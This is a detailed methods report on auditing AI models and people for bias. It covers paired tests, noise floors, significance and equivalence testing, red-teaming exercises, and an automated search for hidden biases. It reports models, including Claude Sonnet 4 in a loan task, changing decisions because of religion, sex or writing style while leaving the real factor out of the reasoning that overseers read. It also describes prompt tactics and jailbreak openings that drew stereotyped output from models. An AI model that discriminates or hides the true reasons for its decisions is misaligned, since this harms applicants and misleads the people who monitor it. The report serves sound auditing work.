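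| Model | Flip rate, sex and name changed | Flip rate, name, age and sex removed | Net gap against women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3-Super | 43.8% | 63.5% | −1.8 points |
| Mistral-Small-3.2 | 12.7% | 13.5% | −0.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 12.0% | 11.9% | +4.4 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 11.7% | 0.5% | +1.7 |
| GPT-4.1-Nano | 9.9% | 4.8% | +0.5 |

Once the name, age and sex are removed, the two versions of a case should be identical, so any remaining flips look like instability. Nemotron, Mistral and DeepSeek changed their answers about as often on these pairs as on the pairs with different patients, or more often. Nemotron's 43.8 per cent is therefore very weak evidence about the effect of sex. Gemini's flips almost disappeared, which suggests that the patient's identity had caused them, though they had gone in both directions and left only a small net gap.

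DeepSeek's result is the most worrying. The model rated the woman less urgent in more than twice as many pairs as it did the man, although its flip rate looks like noise. In chest pain cases, it rated the woman less urgent in 91 pairs and the man less urgent in only 10. The imbalance disappeared when the researchers removed the name, age and sex. This is strong evidence of a bias against women on this task.

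The two studies conflict less than their headline figures suggest, because one reports average differences and the other reports flip rates. *EQUITRIAGE* also cites a French audit based on more than 150,000 hospital admissions, in which a model gave the female version a less severe score about 2.1 per cent more often. This figure is much closer to the net gaps in the table than to the flip rates. The pain study found no consistent sex difference in ratings, but it used a later DeepSeek model and a different task, so it doesn't refute the triage result.

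### Prestige and wording

Factors other than race and sex are also worth testing. Young and Matthews cite another triage audit in which a history of homelessness, psychiatric illness or substance use led models to change patients' priority in harmful ways, while race, language and insurance status did not.

Basu and Chakraborty's method, ICE-Guard, can change the person's name or race in a case, the prestige of a source or qualification, or the wording of a fact, such as from "95% of patients survived" to "5% of patients died". They applied it to 11 models and ten kinds of decision, including lending, hiring and criminal sentencing. On average, decisions changed in 5.8 per cent of the prestige pairs, 5.0 per cent of the wording pairs and 2.2 per cent of the demographic pairs. Basu and Chakraborty conclude that the field has focused too narrowly on demographics.

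Their control weakens that conclusion. When they changed only punctuation or replaced a word with a synonym, about 5 per cent of decisions changed. The averages for prestige and wording barely differ from that figure, and they depend heavily on investment decisions, where the rates were 22.6 and 20.4 per cent. Without those decisions, the averages fall to about 3.9 and 3.3 per cent. Prestige also stands out in hiring, at 10.9 per cent, but with only about 110 pairs the true rate could be from 6 to 18 per cent.

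Some of the prestige pairs also change information that may be relevant to the decision. One pair compares a share recommended by a top-rated JP Morgan analyst with the same share recommended by an amateur investor's blog. The company's accounts are the same in both versions, but a sensible investor might still trust the analyst more. The survival example is a cleaner test because both sentences state the same fact.

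Invented cases may understate the problem. Basu and Chakraborty built another 300 cases from the records of real American defendants and tested GPT-5.2 on them. Its decisions changed in 7.5 per cent of the demographic pairs, 14 per cent of the prestige pairs and 16 per cent of the wording pairs. The rates for the invented criminal cases were all below 4 per cent, but they were averaged over 11 models, so the difference may be partly due to the model.

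### Political even-handedness and other open-ended answers

A chatbot can answer every user but help some less well than others. In *Equal Access, Unequal Interaction*, Amiri-Margavi, Gholami Davodi and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-4 and Llama-3.1-70B for career advice on 30 subjects. Each request began with a line giving the user's age group, sex and immigration status (immigrant or born in the United States). Neither model refused anyone. The researchers then counted features of the answers, including words such as "might" and "could" that make advice sound less certain. GPT-4 used significantly more of these words with younger men. The researchers collected only one answer to each version of a request, so they couldn't measure how much the wording would vary if the same request were repeated.

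Paired prompts can also test a model's political even-handedness. In 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published a test in which each pair of prompts asks for the same kind of help, but from opposing political positions. A pair might ask for an essay defending one party's health policy and an essay defending the other's. The tester can compare whether the model complies, how fully it develops each argument and how many reservations it adds.

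These pairs are less closely matched than two CVs that differ only in the name, because the evidence for two policies may differ in strength. If a model expresses more reservations about one policy, that is therefore weak evidence of political bias. The evidence is stronger if the model expresses more reservations about the same side's policies on many unrelated subjects.

### Generating the tests automatically

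Writing thousands of pairs by hand is slow. *Toward Systematic Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Parziale, Catolino and colleagues, 2025) introduces CAFFE, a system that automates much of this work. The tester first fills in a form modelled on those used in ordinary software testing. The form records the purpose of the prompt, any earlier conversation, the model and its settings, and how similar two answers must be to pass.

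CAFFE then draws on a library of 1,508 stereotypes, each reduced to a topic and two groups. In one entry, the topic is emotional sensitivity and the groups are gay men and straight men. A language model turns each entry into pairs of questions or requests that differ only in the group they mention. The researchers kept generating pairs until further pairs added little new vocabulary, and settled on 12 pairs for each entry and purpose. The tester runs the prompts, and CAFFE scores how similar the two answers in each pair are. Any pair that scores below the threshold fails.

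The scoring is the weak part. Parziale and colleagues tried several measures of similarity on 10,858 pairs, with a pass mark of 0.9 out of 1. GPT-4o mini failed 75 per cent of the pairs under a measure based on which words tend to occur together, but no more than 6.3 per cent under one based on a language model's representation of the text. They chose the first measure because it found the most failures, but nobody knew how many of the answers were unfair, so a higher count could mean more false alarms. They also report no comparison between two answers to the same prompt, which would show how many pairs fail when the prompt is unchanged.

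Many of the questions also have different right answers for the two groups. One pair is about how emotional sensitivity affects the lives of gay men and of straight men. A good answer about gay men might discuss a stereotype that straight men rarely face, and CAFFE could count that difference as a fault.

The form and the generator are still useful. A tester could have the generator write cases that end in a decision, such as whether to invite an applicant to a viewing. A person could then check a sample for pairs in which the group affects the right answer. The tester should also run each prompt at least twice unchanged, to compare the differences in answers between groups with the differences between identical runs.

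## Telling bias from random variation

A language model can give different answers to the same question. In one experiment, a medical AI agent read notes on an invented patient with signs of heart damage and recommended intensive care, but when it read identical notes again, it did not. If the tester had changed the patient's race between the two runs, they could easily have mistaken the different answer for discrimination.

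### Measuring the instability floor

The instability floor is the share of decisions that change when the identical case is simply run again. To measure it, a tester runs each case several times and compares every run with every other. Ten runs give 45 comparisons. If the model says yes seven times and no three times, 7 × 3 = 21 of the 45 comparisons disagree, so the estimated floor for that case is 47 per cent. If the model says yes with probability p, the expected value is

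floor = 2p(1 − p)

The floor is zero when the answer never changes and 50 per cent when the model chooses between two answers at random with equal probability. A low floor doesn't show that the model's decisions are good, because a model that always makes the same mistake also has a floor of zero.

In *Instability Floors*, Bellibatlu and three co-authors ran 16 invented cases through a clinical agent ten times each and recorded six yes-or-no decisions per run. The agent's decisions differed between runs in 8.7 per cent of comparisons. The rate ranged from 2.2 per cent for sending the patient to intensive care to 17.9 per cent for advising caution with controlled drugs. The instructions gave no criteria for that last decision, which may explain part of its instability. All ten runs agreed in 75 of the 96 combinations of case and decision.

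Across six models, the floor ranged from 2.5 to 23.7 per cent. The two smallest models of known size were at opposite ends of that range, so testers should measure the floor on the model they are auditing. They also need more than a handful of cases, because even with 16, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the first agent's floor ran from 5.6 to 11.7 per cent.

Setting the temperature to 0, so that the model always picks the most likely next word, removes much of the variation. This lowered the floor to zero for three of the four models the researchers ran on their own computer, and from 23.8 to 2.7 per cent for the fourth. A model on a commercial service still gave inconsistent answers in 2.3 per cent of comparisons. Such services process many users' requests together, which can slightly alter the arithmetic. Taking the majority answer from five runs helped less, cutting the first agent's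 floor from 8.7 to 5.3 per cent.

Setting the temperature to 0 and taking a majority vote both change the decision-maker being tested. Suppose a model at its normal settings accepts A with probability 0.51 and B with 0.49. The bias is 2 percentage points, but at temperature 0 the model would always accept A and never B. Majority voting also exaggerates gaps between acceptance rates near 50 per cent and shrinks gaps in rare decisions. If the deployed system uses a single answer at an ordinary temperature, the test should do the same.

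The floor must also come from pairs built in the same way as the pairs in the bias test. Young and Matthews used the same random seed for both versions of a case. When the prompt stated race and sex, Gemma 3 12B changed its decision about strong opioids in 5.7 per cent of those pairs. That rate isn't comparable with the model's floor of 17.9 per cent, which came from reruns with different seeds. Reruns of an identical prompt need different seeds because they may otherwise just repeat the same answer. When the researchers also compared different patients across different seeds, the flip rate was 19.3 per cent, slightly above the floor.

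### A flip rate can hide a bias

Suppose that a model accepts A with probability p and B with probability q, and the tester runs each version once. The decisions differ if the model accepts A and rejects B, or the reverse:

expected flip rate = p(1 − q) + q(1 − p)

The floors for the two versions are 2p(1 − p) and 2q(1 − q), which average p(1 − p) + q(1 − q). Subtracting that average from the flip rate leaves p² − 2pq + q², or (p − q)². Therefore

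expected flip rate = average floor + (p − q)²

Suppose the model accepts A with probability 0.40 and B with probability 0.30. The floors, meaning the flip rates between repeated runs on the same input, are 0.48 for A and 0.42 for B, with an average of 0.45. The expected flip rate between A and B is 0.40 × 0.70 + 0.30 × 0.60 = 0.46. The 10-point bias therefore adds one point to the flip rate, and a 5-point bias would add a quarter of a point.

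A tester who measured only A's floor would do even worse, because the flip rate of 0.46 is below A's floor of 0.48 despite the bias. The comparison needs the floors for both versions.

A flip rate within the noise floor does not show that a model is fair. In Young and Matthews' second study, changing the patient's identity altered answers more often than a rerun did, by a median of half a percentage point. On a yes-or-no decision, a 7-point shift in the probability of a "yes" in every case would add only that much to the flip rate. The average difference in answers between patients is the study's better evidence of near-equal treatment.

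### Testing the direction

If the attribute makes no difference, a discordant pair is equally likely to favour A or B, however erratic the model is. McNemar's test, which Quinn McNemar published in 1947, uses this fact. Let b be the number of pairs in which only A succeeded and c the number in which only B did. The test statistic is

z = (b − c) / √(b + c)

Suppose 1,000 pairs include 40 that favour A and 20 that favour B. The net gap is 2 percentage points and z is 20 / √60, or 2.58, which gives a p-value of about 0.01. A split at least this uneven would occur about once in a hundred tests if the attribute had no effect. The flip rate is 6 per cent. If the floor were also about 6 per cent, a tester who looked only at flips would miss the bias. For the 100 letting agents at the start of this report, whose discordant pairs split 10 to 5, the p-value is about 0.2, which is weak evidence of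 a preference.

The formula is an approximation, and software usually offers an exact version based on coin-toss probabilities. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, compared several versions in 9,595 scenarios with no true difference. The exact test produced false alarms only 2 per cent of the time on average, below the 5 per cent allowed, and this strictness makes it miss real differences. They recommend the mid-p version, which subtracts the probability of the observed split from the exact p-value. Its false alarm rate never exceeded 5 per cent in their scenarios. For the 1,000 pairs, the exact p-value is 0.013 and the mid-p value is 0.010. The choice usually matters more when there are few discordant pairs, so the tester should choose a version before seeing the data.

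Like the net gap, McNemar's test can miss opposite biases that cancel out, as when a model favours women for nursing jobs and men for engineering jobs. *Instability Floors* simulates this problem with 300 cases. The test detected a 10-point shift 94 per cent of the time when every case shifted in the same direction, but only 5 per cent of the time when half the cases shifted each way, although the flip rate was almost the same.

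If testers suspect such a pattern, they can name the subgroups in advance and test each one separately. Otherwise they have to run both versions of each case many times to estimate its shift. Detecting a shift from 0.30 to 0.40 in a single case takes about 350 runs of each version.

### How many pairs are enough

For a test at the 5 per cent level with an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true gap, a useful approximation is

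smallest detectable gap = 2.8 × √(flip rate / number of pairs)

With 100 letting agents and a flip rate of 15 per cent, this comes to about 11 points. That test would probably have missed a true gap of 5 points. Rearranging the formula gives the number of pairs needed:

| Flip rate | To detect a 1-point gap | 2-point gap | 5-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7,800 | 2,000 | 310 |
| 20% | 15,700 | 3,900 | 630 |
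| 40% | 31,400 | 7,800 | 1,250 |

Detecting a gap half as large takes four times as many pairs. By the same formula, about 360 pairs would be enough to detect the 10-point bias in the example with acceptance probabilities of 0.30 and 0.40. A tester who instead looked for the one-point increase in the flip rate would need roughly 39,000 test pairs and as many pairs of identical reruns.

Before the test, the floor is a reasonable guess at the flip rate. But *Instability Floors* put the floor at 13.6 per cent in a preliminary estimate from only four cases, and at 8.7 per cent from 16. Planning with the first figure would require 56 per cent more pairs than planning with the second.

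### Repeated cases and shared names

These calculations treat every pair as a separate case. Suppose a tester instead gets 1,000 pairs by running 50 cases 20 times each, and results from the same case have a correlation of 0.3. The usual adjustment divides the number of pairs by 1 + (20 − 1) × 0.3, leaving the equivalent of about 150 independent pairs. Running McNemar's test on all 1,000 would greatly overstate the evidence.

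A simple remedy is to average the differences within each case and analyse the 50 averages. If the attribute has no effect, each average is as likely to be positive as negative. A program can flip their signs at random many times and count how often the resulting overall gap is at least as large as the observed gap. Young and Matthews used 10,000 random sign patterns, and one corrected p-value moved from 0.064 to 0.044 between two interim analyses although its data had not changed. They then used 200,000 patterns.

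Names create the same problem. In Young and Matthews' first study, Gemma 3 12B gave slightly higher pain ratings to all seven other groups than to white men when only the name signalled identity. All seven comparisons used the same white men, so the shared direction is weaker evidence of bias than seven independent gaps would be. Most of the apparent group difference came from one name, Greg Baker. Patients in the other groups averaged 0.13 points above him but only 0.01 above Todd Walsh.

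In a study of employers, applications to the same job or firm are related, so the analysis should group them by firm if the claim is about employers in general.

### Many comparisons

A tester who makes 20 independent comparisons at the 5 per cent level has a 64 per cent chance of at least one false alarm, even if there is no bias. Testing several groups, decisions and models soon produces far more than 20 comparisons.

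Holm's correction limits the chance of any false alarm across a set of comparisons to 5 per cent. The tester sorts the p-values from smallest to largest. With three comparisons, the smallest must be below 0.05 / 3, the next below 0.05 / 2 and the last below 0.05, and the tester stops at the first failure. If the values are 0.01, 0.03 and 0.04, only the first is significant, because 0.03 is above 0.025 and the tester stops there. Controlling the false discovery rate, as Kline and colleagues did for employers, is less strict and suits a search for leads that someone will follow up.

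Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, sent five models 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage, changing only the applicant's name. None of their 36 planned comparisons was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. In Young and Matthews' second study, 25 of the 1,386 comparisons had p-values below 0.05 before correction, and reporting only those 25 would have been very misleading.

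The correction for multiple comparisons must cover every comparison the tester made, including those left out of the report. Splitting the comparisons into small families and correcting each one separately makes the correction weaker, so the tester should define the families in the plan, before seeing the results.

### Showing that a gap is small

A non-significant result is weak evidence of equal treatment, because a small enough test will miss almost any bias. To support a claim that a gap is small, the tester needs an equivalence test. The tester sets a margin, the largest gap that would still count as negligible, and then tests separately whether the true gap is below that margin in A's favour and in B's favour. The claim passes if the 90 per cent confidence interval for the gap lies entirely between minus the margin and plus the margin.

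| Test | Measured gap | 90% interval | Within a 5-point margin? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 pairs, split 40 to 20 | 2 points | 0.7 to 3.3 | Yes |
| 100 letting agents, split 10 to 5 | 5 points | −1.3 to 11.3 | Not shown |

The bias in the 1,000 pairs is statistically significant and smaller than 5 points. The letting-agent test does not show whether there is a bias.

Someone has to justify the margin on non-statistical grounds. A difference of five points might be tolerable for the wording of a newsletter but not for access to emergency care. The choice of margin can also decide the result. Young and Matthews could show that 229 of 238 differences in opioid offers were within 10 points, but only 170 were within 5. Choosing the margin after seeing the intervals would invalidate the test.

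*Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing* (2026) recommends that regulators use equivalence tests because these tests put the burden of proof on the firm. Under an ordinary significance test, a firm can pass by supplying too little data, while a firm with millions of records may fail over a trivial gap. With an equivalence test, more data helps a firm whose prices really are within the permitted margin.

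If there is no true gap, an 80 per cent chance of passing requires about

number of pairs = 8.6 × flip rate / margin²

With a flip rate of 10 per cent, a 2-point margin requires about 2,100 pairs and a 1-point margin about 8,600. Any true gap increases the number of pairs needed. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) gives the same kind of formula for checking that a compressed model performs as well as the original. Its multiplier of 6.2 gives each of the two checks an 80 per cent chance of passing, but the chance of passing both is only about 60 per cent.

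Singh also examined 16 published claims that a compressed model was equivalent to the original, and none had declared a numerical margin in advance. Claims that a model is unbiased can easily have the same weakness. Vohra and Ravikiran collected extra data to find out how large an effect they could rule out. They ruled out a ranking penalty in hiring as large as one reported earlier, but could not do the same for ranking in lending and triage.

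### Reading the probabilities

A language model calculates a probability for each possible next word, and some services let users see these numbers. If a model must answer yes or no immediately, the tester can read the probability of yes. If it is 0.40 for A and 0.30 for B, the tester can see the 10-point shift without hundreds of runs. This is harder if the model reasons first, because its answer then depends on the reasoning it happens to produce.

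Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026), in *Swap, Replicate, Read the Mass*, tested 12 models, most of them built to return a choice from a fixed list instead of text. One set of questions describes two people without enough information to choose between them, so the right answer is "can't tell". The commercial model Jev gave that answer 99.5 per cent of the time and had a bias score near zero. But when the researchers scored its probabilities instead of its chosen answers, they found a stronger lean towards the stereotype in all eleven categories. Asked whether a judge or a line cook spoke proper English, for instance, Jev gave a probability of 0.64 to "can't tell", 0.36 to the judge and 0 to the cook.

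That lean has no effect while a system acts only on the chosen answer, but it could matter if someone removes the "can't tell" option or uses the probabilities to rank people. This kind of hidden bias was not typical, though. For the five other purpose-built models that return probabilities for the whole list, the probability score was no higher than the score from the chosen answers.

Using exact probabilities does not remove every source of arbitrary variation. Rerunning the questions in a different order changed 0.52 per cent of answers, but swapping two options within a question changed up to 73 per cent, depending on the model and category.

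### Certificates over a set of prompts

*Certifying Counterfactual Bias in LLMs* (Chaudhary, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system called LLMCert-B. The tester defines a large set of possible prompts, and the system estimates how often the model's responses to a random draw from that set are unbiased.

In one version, the system starts with two requests that differ only in whether they concern a man or a woman. It adds the same randomly generated opening to both, sends them to the model, and has a program judge whether the two responses show bias. After repeating this with 50 random openings, it calculates a 95 per cent confidence interval for the probability of an unbiased result. Even if all 50 results are unbiased, the interval runs from 93 to 100 per cent, so up to 7 per cent of such prompts could still produce bias. Lowering that limit to below 1 per cent would take about 370 openings,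 all with unbiased results.

The results depend heavily on the opening. Without one, Mistral-7B gave unbiased responses in every gender test. With openings based on jailbreaks, which are texts designed to get round a model's safety training, the intervals averaged 22 to 42 per cent. For GPT-4 they averaged 80 to 96 per cent. All the models date from 2024 or earlier, so these figures mainly demonstrate the method.

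"Certificate" is a strong word for what the method provides. The result covers only the chosen set of prompts and describes the average draw rather than the worst one. A refusal to answer counts as unbiased. The interval accounts for sampling error but not for mistakes by the program that judges bias, and in the gender tests its verdicts matched those of human judges only 76 per cent of the time.

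### A checklist for reporting results

A reader should be able to find the following in any report of a paired test:

- The exact decision-maker, including the model version, provider, settings, instructions and dates of testing, or the way the tester selected the employers or landlords.
- The number of separate cases, names per group and runs of each version, along with the number of failed outputs for each group.
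- All four outcome counts: both accepted, only A accepted, only B accepted and neither accepted.
- The net gap with its confidence interval, from an analysis that groups repeated cases and shared names.
- For AI models, the flip rate for each decision beside the floors for both versions, measured on the same cases at the same settings.
- The smallest gap the test had a good chance of detecting.
- Every comparison the tester made, which of them were planned, and the method of correction.
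- For any claim that a gap is negligible, the margin, the date on which the tester fixed it, and whether the 90 per cent interval lies inside it.
- The result for each individual pair, so that someone else can repeat the analysis.

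## Red-teaming and automated search for biases nobody listed

A tester could satisfy every item on that checklist and still miss an important bias, because a paired test checks only the factor its designer chose to vary. The landlord's model might give Todd's and Darnell's letters the same score but mark down anyone who writes informally. A paired test would reveal this only if someone thought to vary the formality of the writing.

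Test designers tend to start with legally protected groups, and a search without a list can turn up more specific problems. *The Current State of AI Bias Bounties* (2025) describes a contest in which the US Defense Department invited the public to look for biases in a chatbot. The winner, security professional Keith Hoodlet, found that the chatbot discriminated against pregnant women and tended to assume that superior officers were men, often answering "yes, sir!" Swapping male and female names on a set of CVs would not have exposed either bias.

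### How a human red-team exercise works

The first large public exercise took place in 2023 at DEF CON, a hacking conference in Las Vegas. Over two and a half days, 2,244 people tried to make eight language models produce unwanted output on 21 topics, some of them about bias. They held more than 17,000 conversations, according to the organisers' summary in OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024). Some participants came with Black Tech Street, a Tulsa group. Shivaram's *AI is biased. The White House is working with hackers* (2023) reported that one Tulsa entrepreneur was elated to see blatant racism on her screen. The most successful approaches resembled ordinary use, such as asking for a story or sounding sure of the facts.

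In 2024, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) and Humane Intelligence, an American non-profit, ran a red-teaming exercise there that dealt only with bias. IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Evaluation Report* (2025) describes the steps in enough detail for others to copy them.

The organisers first recruited 54 experts who knew the groups concerned, with help from partner institutes in nine Asia-Pacific countries. The experts came from fields such as linguistics, sociology and cultural studies. Before the event, each expert contributed at least ten examples of local bias, and each country's team voted on its priorities. The Indian team added caste to the organisers' list, and the South Korean team added physical appearance. The Vietnamese team described a bias against the young, which arises because people in Vietnam tend to regard their elders as wiser.

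Participants then had to use the models as an ordinary person would, without hacking tricks. The instructions ruled out asking for a story about a Japanese woman who fails at work because women are less capable. They allowed a question from a user who wants to tell the boss that a new colleague perhaps shouldn't stay because she may soon be pregnant. Participants saw only codenames for the models. They could send up to three prompts per attempt, and earned more points for using fewer prompts and bonuses for variety.

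Participants flagged a model's response and explained what was wrong with it. A trained annotator who knew the language then accepted or rejected the claim. Some claims were hard to judge. One participant flagged a model for suggesting only cities in Bihar to a man from that Indian state who was looking for a partner. The organisers thought this objection might be unfair, because many people there look for a partner from their own region. They also concluded that more than one annotator should have reviewed the regional-language responses. A sensible rule is to have two people judge each response separately, without seeing the participant's explanation, and to publish how often they agree.

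Reviewers should also be independent of the developer. At DEF CON in 2024, a panel that included the developer's own staff judged 200 reports of flaws of all kinds in the model OLMo. According to *To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024), the panel most often rejected a report because it showed one example of a known type of failure, with no evidence of a pattern. A demonstration of a systematic flaw earned $500. The panel also began paying $50 for interesting single examples, but received so many that it had to tighten the rules. The software recorded every prompt and response, so participants could not hide the runs in which the model behaved well.

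### What the success rate measures

The Singapore event produced these results:

| | Responses flagged | Accepted by annotators | "Success rate" |
|---|---|---|---|
| **English** | 829 | 408 | 49.2% |
| **Regional languages** | 1,380 | 927 | 67.2% |

The published success rate, about half in English, measures how often annotators agreed with participants that a response was biased. It does not measure how often the models gave biased answers, because the first column contains only responses that a participant had already flagged as biased. If someone tries 50 prompts, flags four responses and has two accepted, the success rate is 50 per cent, although only 4 per cent of the prompts produced an accepted finding.

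Even the 4 per cent would not be a rate of bias in ordinary use, because participants' prompts are not a sample of what real users ask. Participants earn points for failures, so they repeat approaches that work and abandon those that don't.

IMDA treats the higher figure for regional languages as a sign that the models' safeguards are weaker in those languages, but warns that other factors may have contributed. One is that people affiliated with IMDA scored the English responses, while each country's own annotator scored the regional ones, so a stricter standard in English could produce the same difference. Comparing the languages properly would require matched prompts and bilingual annotators who score both versions.

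The ranking of categories has a similar problem, because gender bias's first place mostly reflects where people searched. That category made up 26.1 per cent of accepted findings, but also 25.8 per cent of flagged responses.

The exercise showed that simple, polite prompts could produce stereotyped answers from the models of 2024. Its successor, IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2026), tested for leaks of private data instead, so it can't show whether newer models do better.

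### Turning a find into a paired test

One participant in Singapore asked for a dialogue between three men imprisoned for gambling, drunkenness and illegal drug use. The model called the gambler Kok Wei, the drunk man Siva and the drug user Razif, which are Chinese, Indian and Malay names. The participant flagged this as racial stereotyping. But a model that randomly gave each man a name from a different one of these groups would produce the same match one time in six.

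The find still suggests a good hypothesis. To test it, a tester could write 100 new scenes with the same three offences and count how often the model pairs characters with offences in the same way. The order of the offences should vary, because a model that always introduces a Chinese character first would make him the gambler whenever gambling comes first. The count should exclude the original dialogue, because the participant selected it for its result.

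A rate well above one in six would show that the model associates the offences with ethnic groups when it writes fiction. To test whether the association also affects decisions, the tester could give the model the same drug case once with a Malay name and once with a Chinese name, ask whether to grant bail, and analyse the answers as an ordinary paired test.

Forced-choice questions need particular care. Another participant asked whether a person from Seoul, Jeolla or Gyeongsang was the prettiest, and begged for a single answer. The model chose Seoul, which the prompt had mentioned first. IMDA suspects that models sometimes just pick the first option, and suggests reversing the order to check.

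In *Exposing AI Bias by Crowdsourcing*, Guo, Venkit and colleagues retested the biases reported in a 2023 contest at an American university. The 52 participants had submitted 75 prompts, usually with a screenshot of one response. The researchers converted 66 prompts into a standard form and ran them on nine models, varying the temperature and, for questions with two options, the order of the options. They counted 53 as reproducible.

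That figure is less reassuring than it sounds. A question with two options passed if any of the nine models chose the same option in more than 70 per cent of 20 runs. A model choosing at random would do that about 4 per cent of the time, so at least one of nine such models would do it about 32 per cent of the time. A question could also pass because a model consistently chose the option opposite to the stereotype. A prompt that asked for a story or other free text passed if any model gave one biased response. A stricter retest would specify in advance which model should show the bias and in which direction.

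### A model that proposes the factors

Red-teaming by people is slow, and people overlook some biases. *Biases in the Blind Spot* describes a pipeline that automates both the search and the follow-up test. It looks for factors that change a model's decisions but seldom appear in the reasoning the model writes before deciding. Many developers monitor their models by reading that reasoning, so they could miss these factors.

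The pipeline has five steps:

1. A language model reads 30 varied cases and proposes factors that might sway a biased reader. It doesn't see the tested model's decisions. For each factor, it describes one edit that strengthens the factor and one that weakens it.
2. A model applies both edits to each case to make pairs, and a judge model rates up to 100 pairs for each factor. The factor survives if at least 75 per cent of them change little else that could affect the decision.
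3. The tested model decides some unedited cases. If it cites a factor as a reason in more than 30 per cent of them, the pipeline drops the factor.
4. The tested model decides about 200 pairs for each remaining factor, with more pairs at each later stage. The pipeline drops a factor if the model cites it in more than 30 per cent of the discordant pairs, or if the factor has almost no chance of reaching significance.
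5. The pipeline reports the factors that pass McNemar's test after correction for the number of factors tested.

Stopping early on clear results saves about a third of the model runs. The researchers applied the pipeline to seven models from 2025, including GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The models screened 1,336 CVs for a software job, 2,500 invented loan applications and 1,500 invented university applications.

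The pipeline reported 52 biases, with an average size of 3.4 percentage points and a range from 1.5 to 6.0. Many of them overlap, because changing a pronoun and changing a first name count as separate factors. Every gender result favoured women, and every result on race or ethnicity favoured the minority group, as in most of the later models that Gao and colleagues tested for hiring. Three other factors were new:

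| Factor | Task | Models | Rise in acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal instead of casual writing | Loans | Two Gemma 3 models | 3.3 and 4.4 points |
| Correct English instead of frequent errors | Loans | Two Gemma 3 models, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.1 to 4.8 |
| Fluent Spanish | Hiring | QwQ-32B | 4.0 |

A follow-up on four other models tested whether the Spanish result might reflect a preference for any second language. Adding Spanish to a CV raised acceptance by 3.5 to 5 points, while adding French or German made little difference. This suggests that ethnic associations play a part, but each comparison used only 200 pairs, none was significant after correction, and the follow-up did not include QwQ.

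### The loan and the missing reason

Claude Sonnet 4 approved one of two loan applications and rejected the other, although they differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. It didn't cite religion in its reasoning for either decision. It treated the applicant's level of debt as a decisive problem in the rejection, but decided that the applicant's creditworthiness outweighed the same debt in the approval.

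A difference within a single pair could be noise. But over 2,500 pairs, the model approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often than those from the majority religion, a gap that would be very unlikely by chance alone. When the two decisions in a pair differed, the model cited religion in only 12.4 per cent of its responses.

That percentage is hard to interpret because some pairs may be discordant for reasons other than religion. The published p-value implies about 350 discordant pairs, with about 90 more favouring the minority religion than the majority one. If the other 260 came from ordinary instability, religion decided only about 26 per cent of the discordant pairs. The pipeline would then list the bias as unmentioned even if the model cited religion every time it mattered and at no other time, because 26 per cent is below the 30 per cent cut-off.

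The evidence that religion changed the decisions is therefore strong, but the evidence on how often the model left out its real reason is weaker. Testers could improve the weaker evidence by running each version several times and focusing on cases where the probability of approval clearly shifted.

Moving the cut-off would change the list less than one might expect, because models usually cite a factor either rarely or most of the time. The citation rate was between 20 and 40 per cent in only 8.2 per cent of the factor-model combinations that had discordant pairs.

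### Where the automated search goes wrong

The edits often change more than the intended factor. The quality check removed 235 of the 556 proposed factors (42 per cent). Edits meant to lower the prestige of a candidate's university also replaced a bachelor's degree with a two-year one, and edits meant to make a candidate seem younger removed years of experience. Dropping these factors was right, but the pipeline never properly tested them, so a report that doesn't list age bias in hiring is not evidence that the model treats older candidates fairly.

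Some flawed edits also get through. In the published example of formal writing, the casual applicant wants a loan for a nice holiday with some great times, while the formal applicant wants one so that "my family and me" can recharge and create lasting memories. The formal version adds a family, which might matter more to a lender than the style.

The judge model that checked whether a reason had been cited agreed with human annotators on 84 of 100 samples. It tended to flag citations where people saw none, so the pipeline discards some hidden biases. This particularly affected Grok 4.1 Fast, which often mentions an applicant's background and then calls it irrelevant.

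A factor can be a bias even if the model cites it. When the researchers reused their test of correct English in hiring, correct English raised acceptance by 21.5 points, far more than any of the 52 reported biases. The pipeline excluded it because the model cited it in 79 per cent of its reasoning. This makes sense when looking for hidden factors, but a tester checking whether a system is biased should keep the cited factors and report them separately.

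Chance also affects which biases the pipeline lists. In five runs of the loan test on one model, it found a gender bias every time but an ethnicity bias only twice. In another check, the researchers rewrote the hiring edits three times for nine factors. The four factors that the pipeline had reported raised acceptance by an average of 1.6 points, while the five it had not reported raised it by 2.0. A factor's absence from the list is therefore weak evidence that it has no effect.

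The pipeline found most of the hidden biases that the researchers planted to test it, so it is useful for suggesting possible biases to check with paired tests. Testers can also give it factors that people found in a red-teaming exercise.

### Challenging human decisions

A hiring panel can't judge thousands of edited CVs. Organisations that worry about unknown biases in their decisions often appoint a devil's advocate, someone assigned to argue against the option the group prefers. Experiments suggest that this helps less than having a member who really disagrees.

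In 2002 the psychologists Stefan Schulz-Hardt, Marc Jochims and Dieter Frey gave small groups a business decision and let them request more articles about it. Groups whose members already agreed mostly asked for articles that supported their view. Real disagreement reduced this tendency more than a devil's advocate did. In 2001, Charlan Nemeth and two colleagues had found that a sincere dissenter prompted more original thinking than any of three versions of the devil's advocate. Their experiment measured the quality of people's thinking, so it doesn't show that dissent reduces bias.

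People can also run counterfactual tests on their own judgments. In 1984 Charles Lord, Mark Lepper and Elizabeth Preston gave supporters and opponents of the death penalty two studies on whether it deters murder, with opposite findings. People rated the study that supported their view as better research, and an instruction to be unbiased made little difference. The researchers told another group to ask themselves, at each step, whether they would have judged the study the same way if it had found the opposite. This "consider the opposite" instruction largely removed the bias.

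Thomas Mussweiler, Fritz Strack and Tim Pfeiffer tried a similar instruction on car experts in 2000. The experts valued a used car after hearing either a high or a low price for it, and their valuations leaned towards that price. The valuations leaned less when the researchers first asked the experts for arguments against the price.

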